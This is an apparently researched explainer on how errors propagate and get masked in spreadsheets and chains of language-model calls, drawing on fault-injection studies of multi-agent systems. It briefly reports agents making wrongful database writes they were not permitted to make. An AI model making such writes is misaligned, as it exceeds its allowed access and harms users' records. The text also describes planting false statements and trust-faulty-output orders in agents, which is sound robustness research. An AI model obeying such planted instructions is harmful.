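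Errors are spread unevenly across working spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues confirmed 117 errors in 25 spreadsheets, but nine had none, and two from a single organisation had 66 between them. If the errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, probably every spreadsheet would have had at least one. The spreadsheets varied a lot in size, which must explain part of the unevenness, but people also varied a lot in how much care they took. An average error rate therefore exaggerates how many spreadsheets contain errors and understates how bad the worst ones are.

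Model calls with the same prompt can also fail together, as when call B's prompt omits the 30-day rule. A model's errors can also depend on one another when it builds on its own earlier output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the more mistakes a model had made in a long answer, the less likely it was to get the next part right. This held for most of the tasks and for both reasoning and ordinary models, though models writing code were more robust. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones, so the failed edit may explain only part of that drop.

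This second kind of dependence leads to more errors after the first one and makes recovery less likely. It doesn't change the chance of at least one error, because before the first error there is no mistake for later calls to build on. Calls A and B don't have this dependence, since each call receives only the complaint in its own row.

### When a later step hides the error

*Masking* occurs when a later node gives the right output even though its input was wrong. If call A misreads the amount in complaint 60, and call B correctly labels that complaint "not valid", SUMIF skips the row, so the mistake never reaches H1.

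To see what masking does to a long chain, let *m* be the chance that a step gives the right output from a wrong input, and let e(*k*) be the chance that the value is wrong after *k* steps. There are two ways for the value to be wrong after the next step. Either it was wrong already and the step did not mask the error, or it was right and the step introduced one:

e(*k*+1) = e(*k*)(1 − *m*) + (1 − e(*k*))*p*

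Without masking (*m* = 0), this gives the same results as the first formula. Otherwise, the error probability rises until the steps remove errors as fast as they add them. Setting e(*k*+1) equal to e(*k*) shows that it levels off at *p*/(*p* + *m*). For *p* = 2% and *m* = 10%, that is 2/12, or about 17%.

| Steps | Error probability without masking | With 10% masking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
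| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |

Masking at this rate helps only a little in a short chain. The level at which the error probability stops rising also depends heavily on *m*. At 1% masking, it is 67%.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of language models on multiplication and logic puzzles, derives the same recursion and concludes that a long chain almost certainly ends in a wrong answer when masking is rare, which happens when different inputs hardly ever lead to the same output. Multiplication is such a case, because a wrong intermediate product should spoil the final one. Yet when the models multiplied a four-digit by a two-digit number, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the working. The study's explanation is that the models had probably memorised many products from their training data, so the answer did not really depend on the steps written above it. The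 experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose error rates are long out of date. But the result is still a reason for caution about *m*, since a model call, unlike a formula, may reach a right answer without relying on its wrong input.

The recursion also assumes that a later step can still mask a wrong value, however long that takes. Sometimes a person or program acts on the value first. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that figure rises to about 60%. With these invented probabilities, recovery only slows the losses, and about 1% of runs are left after 1,000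 steps. In the example workbook, paying a customer or publishing the reserve based on a wrong value would be an irreversible failure.

### Three conditions for a visible failure

Software testers have studied masking for decades because a test that checks only a program's output cannot find a fault whose effect disappears before it reaches the output. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three conditions for a fault to cause a wrong output. The program must execute the faulty code, the code must corrupt an internal value, and the corrupted value must change the output.

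All three conditions apply to the example workbook. The missing 30-day rule has no effect until someone complains about an older purchase. A formula that points to the wrong cell does no harm while that cell holds the same number as the right one. The misread amount in complaint 60 does corrupt a value, but that value never reaches the total.

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents a way to estimate the three probabilities by experiment. The tester first runs the program on random inputs and counts how often it reaches a given line. The tester then makes a small change to that line and counts how often the change alters the program's data. Finally, the tester stops the program just after the line, replaces a value with a random one and lets the program continue. If 3 out of 10 such replacements change the output, the estimated chance that an error at this point reaches the output is 0.3. To run the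 same replacement test in a spreadsheet, the tester types a wrong amount over E18 and checks whether H1 changes.

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses a small program to show how an error can vanish. The program should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4, but it mistakenly multiplies the number by 3 in the first step. For the input 5, it gets 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is right. For the input 4, it gets 12 instead of 6, and the output is 0 instead of 2.

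Taking a remainder turns many different inputs into a few outputs, as do labels, rounding and totals. Voas and Miller warn that operations that do this tend to conceal faults. They advise programmers to keep such operations small and to make more of the intermediate values visible. A spreadsheet already makes them visible, since anyone can look at columns E and F.

Measured rates of masking in software vary widely. Jahangirova and colleagues tested 386 real faults in Java programs one function at a time and found practically no masking. When they ran a whole program on realistic inputs, with 132 of the faults, the rate was 11.4%. Earlier studies reported rates from 5% to 78%, partly because they defined masking differently, and the 78% came from only 12 faults. Since the 11.4% covers a whole run of many steps, the 10% *per step* in the table above is probably far too optimistic for ordinary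 code. It may be reasonable for a step that reduces a long text to one of two labels.

Masking also leaves the fault in place. The program above gives the right answer for 5 and the wrong one for 4, so a person who tests it only with 5 will trust it.

### What errors did to 25 working spreadsheets

The best evidence on how often spreadsheet errors reach a result comes from the same 25 spreadsheets. For each of the 117 errors that the developers had confirmed, Powell and colleagues corrected every cell where it occurred. They then traced the cells that depended on the corrected ones and recorded how much the affected cell they considered most important changed. If no other cells depended on the corrected ones, they recorded the largest change among the corrected cells.

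Forty-seven of the 117 errors (40%) changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell contained the same value as the right one. (The paper once gives the total as 177, but its own table shows that this is a misprint.)

The other 70 errors changed a number. Twelve affected percentages, which moved by 22% on average. Of the 58 that affected other amounts, 24 had effects below $10,000, and the largest effect was above $100 million. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 errors. Correcting 47 of these changed the cell by less than 10% of its uncorrected value, and correcting four changed it by more than 100%. Only eleven of the 25 spreadsheets contained an error with any effect.

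Two spreadsheets supplied more than half of the errors, but excluding them would barely change the 40% share of errors that had no effect. The share was 41% in those two and 39% in the others.

The 40% figure probably overstates the chance that a newly made error is harmless, because the researchers suspect that developers notice and fix errors that disturb important results, leaving a disproportionate share of harmless ones. But an error "with effect" did not necessarily influence a decision. Many spreadsheets had hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else, and in many cases an error affected only the cell it was in. The researchers also measured each error separately, so we can't tell how far errors in the same spreadsheet cancelled out.

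Some developers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but left it alone because the answer was correct. That is defensible for a spreadsheet that nobody will use again. But if people refill the spreadsheet every month, the two cells that happen to be equal today may differ next time.

### Following an error along its paths

The size of an error in the result depends on the *sensitivity* of each link in the dependency graph, which is how much a node's output changes per unit change in one input. An extra pound in E18 adds a pound to H1 if the row is labelled "valid" and nothing if it is labelled "not valid", so the sensitivity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

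Suppose the company adds two ordinary formulas to the workbook. H3 estimates legal costs as 5% of the total in H1, and H4 adds H1 and H3. If call A overstates a valid claim by £100, the error reaches H4 by two paths. The direct path from H1 has a sensitivity of 1, and the path through H3 has a sensitivity of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The two sensitivities add up to 1.05, so H4 is £105 too high.

This works in any dependency graph, as long as the changes are small and the formulas smooth. Multiply the sensitivities along each path, then add up the paths:

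change in result ≈ change in cell × (sum over all paths of the product of sensitivities along the path)

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) credits the rule to Bauer (1974). Listing every path soon becomes impractical, because a graph with 20 stages and two routes through each has more than a million paths. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) gives the usual shortcut, which works through the nodes in the order of calculation. At each node, it multiplies the sensitivity of each incoming link by the total already found for the precedent that link comes from, then adds the products to get the node's own total. This takes only one multiplication per link.

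Paths can also offset each other. If H3 were an insurer's 5% contribution and H4 subtracted it, the total sensitivity would be 0.95.

There is no formula for calculating a model call's sensitivity, but one can measure it. JCGM (2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes how to do this for physical measurements by changing one input, holding the others constant and recording the output. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems of model calls, estimating how each call responds to a changed input and combining the responses along the graph. A single comparison is not enough, because a model's answer can vary even when its input doesn't.

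### Why a total can be better than its parts

If many cells contain unknown errors, the error in their total depends on whether those errors cancel. For independent errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, the general rule in JCGM is to multiply each input's typical error (its standard deviation) by the result's sensitivity to that input, square the products, add them and take the square root.

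If each of the 600 valid £200 claims has a random error of typically 2%, or £4, the typical error in their £120,000 total is √600 × £4, or about £98. That is less than 0.1% of the total, compared with typically 2% for a single claim.

The benefit disappears if the errors have a common source, such as one node that many others depend on. Suppose instead that all the customers paid in euros, and the sheet converts every claim with the same exchange rate from cell J1. If J1 is 2% too high, all 600 amounts are 2% too high, and the total is too high by the same 2%, or £2,400.

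JCGM illustrates this with ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Treating the ten errors as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the series, but the correct figure is 1 ohm.

Errors can also be in the same direction without a shared cell. Leaving out delivery charges in call A always makes the claim smaller, so the errors do not cancel out over more such rows.

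### Thresholds and lookups

The path rule fails when a formula's output jumps. *Proving Programs Robust* identifies branches and loops as frequent causes of jumps in programs, and IF is the spreadsheet version of a branch. Rounding also causes jumps. Suppose the company rounds its total up to the next £10,000. The correct total of £120,000 stays the same. If H1 is £200 too low, the rounded figure is still £120,000, so rounding masks the error. If H1 is £200 too high, the rounded figure is £130,000, which makes the error fifty times as large.

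If the true total were equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding steps, a £200 error would change the rounded total in only 2% of cases, but by £10,000 each time, so the average change would still be £200. Rounding would hide the error in the other 98% of cases, making the result look more stable than it is.

Lookups can be worse because neighbouring rows in a table may be unrelated. If call A returned a product code instead of a price, and another formula looked up the price, one wrong character could turn a £40 lamp into a £900 sofa. Excel's VLOOKUP function adds to the risk because it looks for an approximate match unless the user asks for an exact one. In an example from ICAEW, someone selects "Linen" from a list of trousers and VLOOKUP returns the entry for "Cropped" without an error message. With an exact match, a code that isn't in the table at least produces a visible error.

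### The example workbook with 2% errors

Suppose calls A and B each make errors independently in 2% of rows, about the error rate of the best models in a single try on the selected questions. Both are right in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of rows. The remaining 3.96%, about 40 of the 1,000 rows, contain at least one wrong answer. If each call's error rate were 3%, it would be 59 rows. If invalid claims also average £200, the expected effects on H1 are as follows.

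| Error | Expected number | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claim labelled "not valid" | 12 | £2,400 too low |
| Invalid claim labelled "valid" | 8 | £1,600 too high |
| Wrong amount in a valid claim | 12 | depends on the amounts |
| Wrong amount in an invalid claim | 8 | none |

On average, the wrong labels make the total £800 too low, an error of 0.7%. There are more valid claims than invalid ones, so the same error rate removes more money than it adds, and averaging over many reruns would not remove this shortfall. The total also varies by chance, but if every claim were for exactly £200, it would rarely be more than about £2,600, or roughly 2%, from the correct figure.

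The effect of the wrong amounts is harder to predict, because a total dilutes many small errors well but gives little protection against a single large one. If call A left a £50 delivery charge out of all 12 valid claims, the total would fall by another £600. If it added a zero to one £200 claim, the total would rise by £1,800, more than twice the average net effect of all 20 wrong labels.

It protects even less against a mistake that many rows share. If the forgotten 30-day rule makes call B accept 100 claims that should be rejected, the total is about £20,000, or 17%, too high.

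An accurate total is also weak evidence that individual rows are correct. If the company uses column F to decide whom to pay, 12 customers with valid claims get nothing and 8 others get money they are not owed. These errors don't offset each other, because each decision depends on a single row.

The total that Call C receives is almost certainly not exact, but it is probably within a few per cent of the truth unless there was a large slip or a shared mistake. If Call C recommends a round figure, it may well suggest the same reserve for £119,200 as for £120,000, which would be masking by rounding. Call C cannot recognise the error, because its prompt contains only the total, and £119,200 is as plausible as £120,000, while £140,000 would look plausible too.

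Call C's own mistakes are more dangerous than you would expect from one cell among 2,002, because no other answer dilutes them. If call A adds a zero to one ordinary claim, H1 is 1.5% too high, but if call C adds a zero to the reserve, the company sets aside ten times as much as it should. An ordinary formula in H2, such as `=1.1*H1` for a 10% safety margin, would turn the £800 shortfall into £880 but add no new error.

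## Measured error propagation in chains of model calls

Researchers measure how much of an error a model call passes on by deliberately introducing an error into one call and tracking its effect on later calls.

Nearly all of these experiments use *agents*. An agent is a model with a role, such as planner or checker, that makes one or more calls and sends its output to other agents. It often receives the original task and messages from several other agents, while call C receives one number. Differences in how much information each call received explain much of the disagreement between the experiments.

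### Two runs that differ in one edit

The most detailed experiment is in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, which presents a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). The researchers ran each question twice through the same workflow with the same model. In the second run, they made a small, fluent edit to a text the agents received, such as changing a date, name or quantity. The first run's answer served only for comparison, so it did not have to be right.

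A judge model then compared the two versions of each agent's input and the two versions of its output. It scored each difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual error, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

From these scores, REPA estimates two things for every agent. The first is how its input is put together, meaning how much of a difference in the source text or in earlier agents' messages ends up in what this agent reads. The second is how the agent responds:

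difference in input = *A* × (differences in the source text and in earlier outputs)

difference in output = *M* × difference in input

*A* and *M* are tables of numbers because one type of error can turn into another, as when a factual error in the input comes out as invented content. If all errors were measured on a single scale, *A* and *M* would be ordinary multipliers. Estimating them separately is useful because they call for different repairs. If *A* is large, the workflow shows the agent too much of the faulty material. If *M* is large, the agent treats what it reads as correct, and a better prompt or model might help.

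Suppose one call summarises a customer's email and another drafts the reply from both the email and the summary. A date in the email is changed, which scores as a difference of 0.4. If the summarising call has a response of 0.5, its summary differs by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the email and the summary each count for half of the drafting call's input, that input differs by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the drafting call has a response of 0.8, the reply differs by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

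The researchers estimated the multipliers on one set of questions and then kept them fixed. For a new question, they measured only the difference where the error entered and used the multipliers to calculate the differences at later steps in the workflow. This is the same path rule used for spreadsheets, except that measured responses replace sensitivities and each round of feedback is written out as separate nodes. Unlike sensitivities, REPA's multipliers are never negative, so the method cannot represent a message on one path that cancels an error arriving on another.

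### What the injected errors did to the answers

The researchers tested six workflows with three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared text received the faulty version, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

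The loss of accuracy also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh, where agents exchange messages with many others, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with rounds of feedback. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow before the errors were introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received them.

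If the shared text is false, an agent that reads it faithfully will repeat the falsehood, and no other agent has the true version, so the large losses don't really show a small error growing. The drop of 2 to 4 points is better evidence of how a local error travels. For a system that is right 35% of the time, losing 3 points means losing about one correct answer in twelve. Most local errors in this experiment therefore did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one, perhaps because the other agents still had the true text. The real share of correct answers lost may be somewhat higher, since any answers that changed from wrong to right would offset some of the losses.

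*From Spark to Fire* (2026) suggests why meshes might be fragile. The researchers planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the statement advanced one agent at a time. In their model, repeated exposure also makes adoption more likely. In a simple version, an agent accepts an error from each sender with chance *b*, so its chance of accepting it from at least one of *k* senders is 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ. If *b* is 20%, an agent accepts the error 20% of the time with one sender and 59% of the time with four.

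### Good rankings, poor magnitudes

REPA predicts quite well which conditions let errors through. For the three models, the correlation between the conditions' ranking by predicted effect and their ranking by measured effect was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. A simpler method that ignored the agents between the injected error and the final output reached only 0.36 to 0.58. So measuring calls one at a time and combining the results seems to capture something about the whole workflow.

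REPA can help a user tell which of two workflows is more fragile, but it is much less useful for predicting how wrong either result would be. On the scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test over ten subject areas, the average rank correlation was 0.81, but the accuracy of the predicted sizes varied widely. The average error was 0.02 for questions about DNA and 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, although the ranking was good in both.

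The scoring behind these predictions was not fully blind, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* acknowledges. The judge model was given information about the intended injection and told not to treat it as evidence. The researchers checked a newer scoring procedure against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they say this check does not validate the older scores. The simpler method used the same scores as REPA, so this information probably doesn't explain all of REPA's advantage, but it could make both methods look better than they are.

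The researchers also ran the calculation backwards to find the agent at fault. REPA identified it in 77% of cases, against 43% for a method that picked the agent whose output had changed most. It also raised fewer false alarms, 5% instead of 23%. However, the fault was easy to detect, because the researchers had disabled the first agent, which returned a notice that no answer was available. The judge checked only whether each output had any real content, so a wrong answer such as the label in F43 would have passed. The 77% therefore does not apply to silent errors.

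The same caution applies to a repair test in which the researchers disabled some agents and could restore only one. Accuracy was 0.17 with the faults, 0.31 after restoring the agent selected by REPA, and 0.32 in the undamaged workflow.

Applying the method to another workflow requires about 100 paired measurements per agent. The researchers chose that number because the estimates changed little with more. In a spreadsheet, a column of 1,000 cells with the same prompt would count as one agent, so the whole column would need only about 100 measurements.

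### When later calls rewrite the answer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) mainly followed errors that the models made themselves, whereas in REPA the experimenters introduced the errors. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts and calculated a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

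In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last, which means errors decreased along the chain by this measure. But factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement comes from a change of model. Third agents and LLaMA-3-70B have the same average score, 0.272413, and the averages for first agents and GPT-5.3 also match exactly. So GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote the first answer and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote the third. LLaMA-3-70B might have scored better than GPT-5.3 in any position.

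Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. The final score was about 0.27 with LLaMA last and about 0.33 with GPT-5.3 last, still well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 had scored as the first agent in the main runs. This suggests, roughly, that a little over half of the drop came from rewriting and the rest from ending with a different model.

The researchers also matched claims between one answer and the next, which shows where the drop comes from:

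| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors were corrected far more often than they grew. But some of the improvement came from later calls deleting claims instead of fixing them. Deleting a doubtful sentence may improve an essay, but leaving a doubtful amount out of the example workbook would make the total too low.

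The chain's factual accuracy was 0.769, lower than that of a single call with retrieved documents (0.815) or without them (0.792). The study's design also included injected errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Its evidence is about short chains in which every agent can reread the question.

### Who repairs an error

An error can disappear because the agent that made it notices, because another agent does, or by luck. *MASIF* (2026) sorted local errors in the logs of agent systems by outcome. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A coordinating agent intervened in 9.8%, and a later agent with no coordinating role compensated in only 1.4%.

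These shares depend on how the systems were built, and a system with few downstream agents gives them few chances to repair anything. Still, the shares suggest that errors in spreadsheets are less likely to be repaired. An agent can run code, see it fail and try again, but call B sends one reply and gets no feedback on it. A basic embedded model call therefore lacks the most common kind of repair. The workbook also has no coordinating agent, so only a later call can repair the error, and that was the rarest kind of repair in the logs.

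Adding an agent does not reliably prevent harmful actions. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with systems that had a separate agent for the database, and found no detectable change in wrongful writes, meaning changes to records that the agent should not have made. In one combination, a small model handling airline requests, wrongful writes fell from 28 to 14, but the system did nothing or ran out of steps in 35 more cases.

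### Lines, loops and committees

If repair depends on what later agents can see, the shape of the graph should matter. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six systems of three shapes. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, agents talk back and forth as equals. A hierarchical system adds an agent above the others, such as a judge who hears two debaters.

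The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by changing its messages directly. By default, the second method put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. Performance, scored from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The hierarchical systems lost the least and the linear ones the most with both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

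These models are old, so the sizes of the drops are out of date, but the explanation does not depend on the model. The agent at the top of a hierarchy could choose a good answer over a bad one because it received several answers to the same problem, while the last agent in a line received only one. The advantage comes from having several attempts at one task, which a hierarchy does not guarantee. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that when the agents under a coordinator work on different subtasks, no work is duplicated, so every part has to be right. Calls A and B, for example, feed the same total, but neither can replace the other.

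The drop in performance also depended on the type of task. It was 22.6 points on writing code and 9.9 on mathematics, but only about 5 on translation and on judging texts. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only coding tasks, which may have widened their gap to the hierarchical systems but cannot easily explain the gap between the linear and flat systems.

Huang and colleagues found that injected errors sometimes improved the result, by up to 12.1% in a debate system that judged texts. That test had only 80 items, so chance may partly explain the improvement.

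A newer study with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 found the same weakness in linear systems. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems. For each type, they counted how many of the tasks that a system normally solved it could still solve. MetaGPT is a line of agents that write software. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and has a judge that can send an answer back for revision. The ranges below cover the two models:

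| Injected fault | MetaGPT (line) | Table-Critic (loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles in an agent's prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague task | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent's faulty output | 0% | 6–71% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that ruin linear workflows. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because the two systems did different work, and a broken plan may do more damage in programming than in reading a table. The figure also seems to be based on DeepSeek-V3's result for faulty plans. With GPT-5, the gap between the two systems is about 33 points.

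The results for different faults within MetaGPT are easier to interpret. More than 93% of its tasks survived duplicated or misdirected messages, because fixed rules filter these out. When the researchers instead replaced facts with plausible falsehoods, which such rules don't catch, only 45% of tasks survived with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

MetaGPT did benefit from a shared record of earlier messages that all its agents could read. When the researchers deleted essential information from one message, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. Camel, a two-agent system without such a record, still solved about 67%. Here too the two systems did different tasks, and Camel solved only about a third of its tasks even without faults. It probably solved some of those by luck and would have failed them on a second try anyway, which makes the fault look more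 harmful than it was.

In the experiment in the table's last row, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answers without checking them, then put errors into the reasoning behind those answers. The system solved 6% of its usual tasks with GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. Following instructions better therefore makes a model perform worse when the instruction is bad. Call C is in a similar position, although its prompt contains no instruction to trust the total.

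### A factor of 17 that does not count wrong answers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinating agent reduces this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time.

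The 17.2 comes from the logs of each run. It estimates how much extra work arises from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues also define an amplification factor for whole tasks, which is the failure rate of the team divided by that of a single agent, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper give even lower values for most arrangements:

| Arrangement | Factor from the logs | Failures relative to one agent |
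|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The independent agents are also a poor model of a chain, because no agent reads another's output and errors therefore cannot pass from one agent to the next. A final step joins their answers without comparing them, so the system has no step that removes errors.

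Kim and colleagues found that, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, the factor from the logs had no significant effect of its own on performance once they accounted for other properties of the system. They conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences in performance better than error propagation does.

Their results on individual tasks make this plausible. Agents under a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where several agents can research different questions at once. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it in three turns. A team split these steps among different agents and used much of its fixed budget on messages, which suggests that long chains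 can fail because they waste effort, even if no error spreads.

Rounding and unit-conversion mistakes affected 20.9% to 24.1% of single-agent runs. The share fell to 18.3% with a coordinator but rose to 26.4% in the arrangement with both a coordinator and debate, where rounding errors passed from agent to agent. An ordinary formula would avoid most of these mistakes.

### How far the independence assumption holds

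The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that calls err independently and that one wrong step always spoils the result. Almost all the error-injection results contradict the second assumption. In MetaGPT, about half of the tasks still succeeded after a faulty plan, and success fell to zero only under the order to trust faulty output. The formula therefore overestimates the risk of failure from a single local error when other agents have the facts.

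The first assumption fails in the other direction, because a contradictory task or a false source reaches many calls at once and they go wrong together. A call can also make more errors than its normal rate suggests when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found for long answers. Calls A and B avoid this problem, but it would appear in a column where every cell receives the answer from the cell above, for instance to keep a running summary of the complaints.

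None of the five main research groups measured each call's error rate on correct inputs and then compared the whole chain's error rate with the formula's prediction. Their results show in which direction chains depart from the formula, but they do not provide a correction factor that would apply to another workflow.

In the example workbook, whether a later call can catch an error depends on the input it receives. Suppose the company adds call D, which drafts a reply to each customer. If call D receives only the label in column F, it will refuse every valid claim that call B has labelled "not valid". If it also receives the complaint, it can detect that the label contradicts it.

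That does not necessarily improve the results. At an error rate of 2%, column F has 20 wrong labels and 980 right ones. *Hallucination Cascade* reports that agents corrected 35% of claims. If call D corrects the same share of the wrong labels, it fixes 7. If it also overrules 1% of the right ones, it adds about 10 new errors, so the replies contain more errors than the labels did. Call D would have to leave at least 99.3% of the correct labels alone before it reduced the total number of errors. This threshold rises as call B becomes more accurate.

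## Shared mistakes and the limits of repeating a call

The calculations for the example workbook treated errors in different rows as independent. But the calls in column F all go to the same model, with a prompt copied down from one original, and they often read the same source. If every prompt refers to the refund rules in cell J2, an outdated rule there puts the same wrong information in every call. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, too, a faulty text did far more damage when every agent read it than when only one did.

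A *shared error* is a mistake that several calls make together because they use the same model, prompt or input. Shared errors don't necessarily change the average error rate, but they make the number of errors in any one column much harder to predict.

### How correlation widens the error count

Suppose each of *n* calls is wrong with probability *p*. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single call's error is *p*(1 − *p*). If the calls err independently, the variance of the total number of errors is *n* times that. If their errors are correlated, each call also adds a term for each of the *n* − 1 others:

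variance of the error count = *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two calls' errors. It is 0 if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, and 1 if the two always fail together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same formula for the number of correct votes in a team of models.

With 1,000 rows and *p* = 2%, column F has 20 wrong labels on average. If *r* = 0, the standard deviation is about 4, so most columns have between 16 and 24. If *r* = 0.05, the last bracket is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, and the standard deviation rises to about 32.

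Even a correlation of 0.05 can leave people with very different numbers of errors. It is roughly what results if 19 out of 20 people write a prompt that mislabels 1.3% of rows and the twentieth writes one that mislabels 16%. With 1,000 rows each, 19 workbooks have about 13 wrong labels and one has about 160, so none has the average of about 20. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because most published measurements are of a different correlation, the one between several models answering the same question.

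Adding rows to the column doesn't solve the problem, because the variance of the average falls towards *p*(1 − *p*)*r* but never below it, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows for votes. With the figures above, the error rate would still vary by about 3 percentage points from one builder's column to another's, even with a million rows.

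Shared errors also tend to go in one direction. Random mislabels partly cancel, which is why 20 of them left the total in H1 only £800 too low on average. Now suppose 60 of the 400 invalid complaints come from customers who have already had a refund, and the prompt leads call B to treat all 60 as valid. Each error raises the total, which ends up £12,000, or 10%, too high. With ten times as many complaints, the chance variation from random mislabels would shrink from about 0.7% of the total to 0.2%, but the refund mistake would still add 10%.

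### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers ran into shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. This makes a system much more reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

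Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight did in two of those. The paper's test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students working separately all compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

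Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that may also apply to models. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove individual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. They concluded that voting can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from a single, small application. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

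### Whether different models make different mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so asking models from different companies may only partly solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

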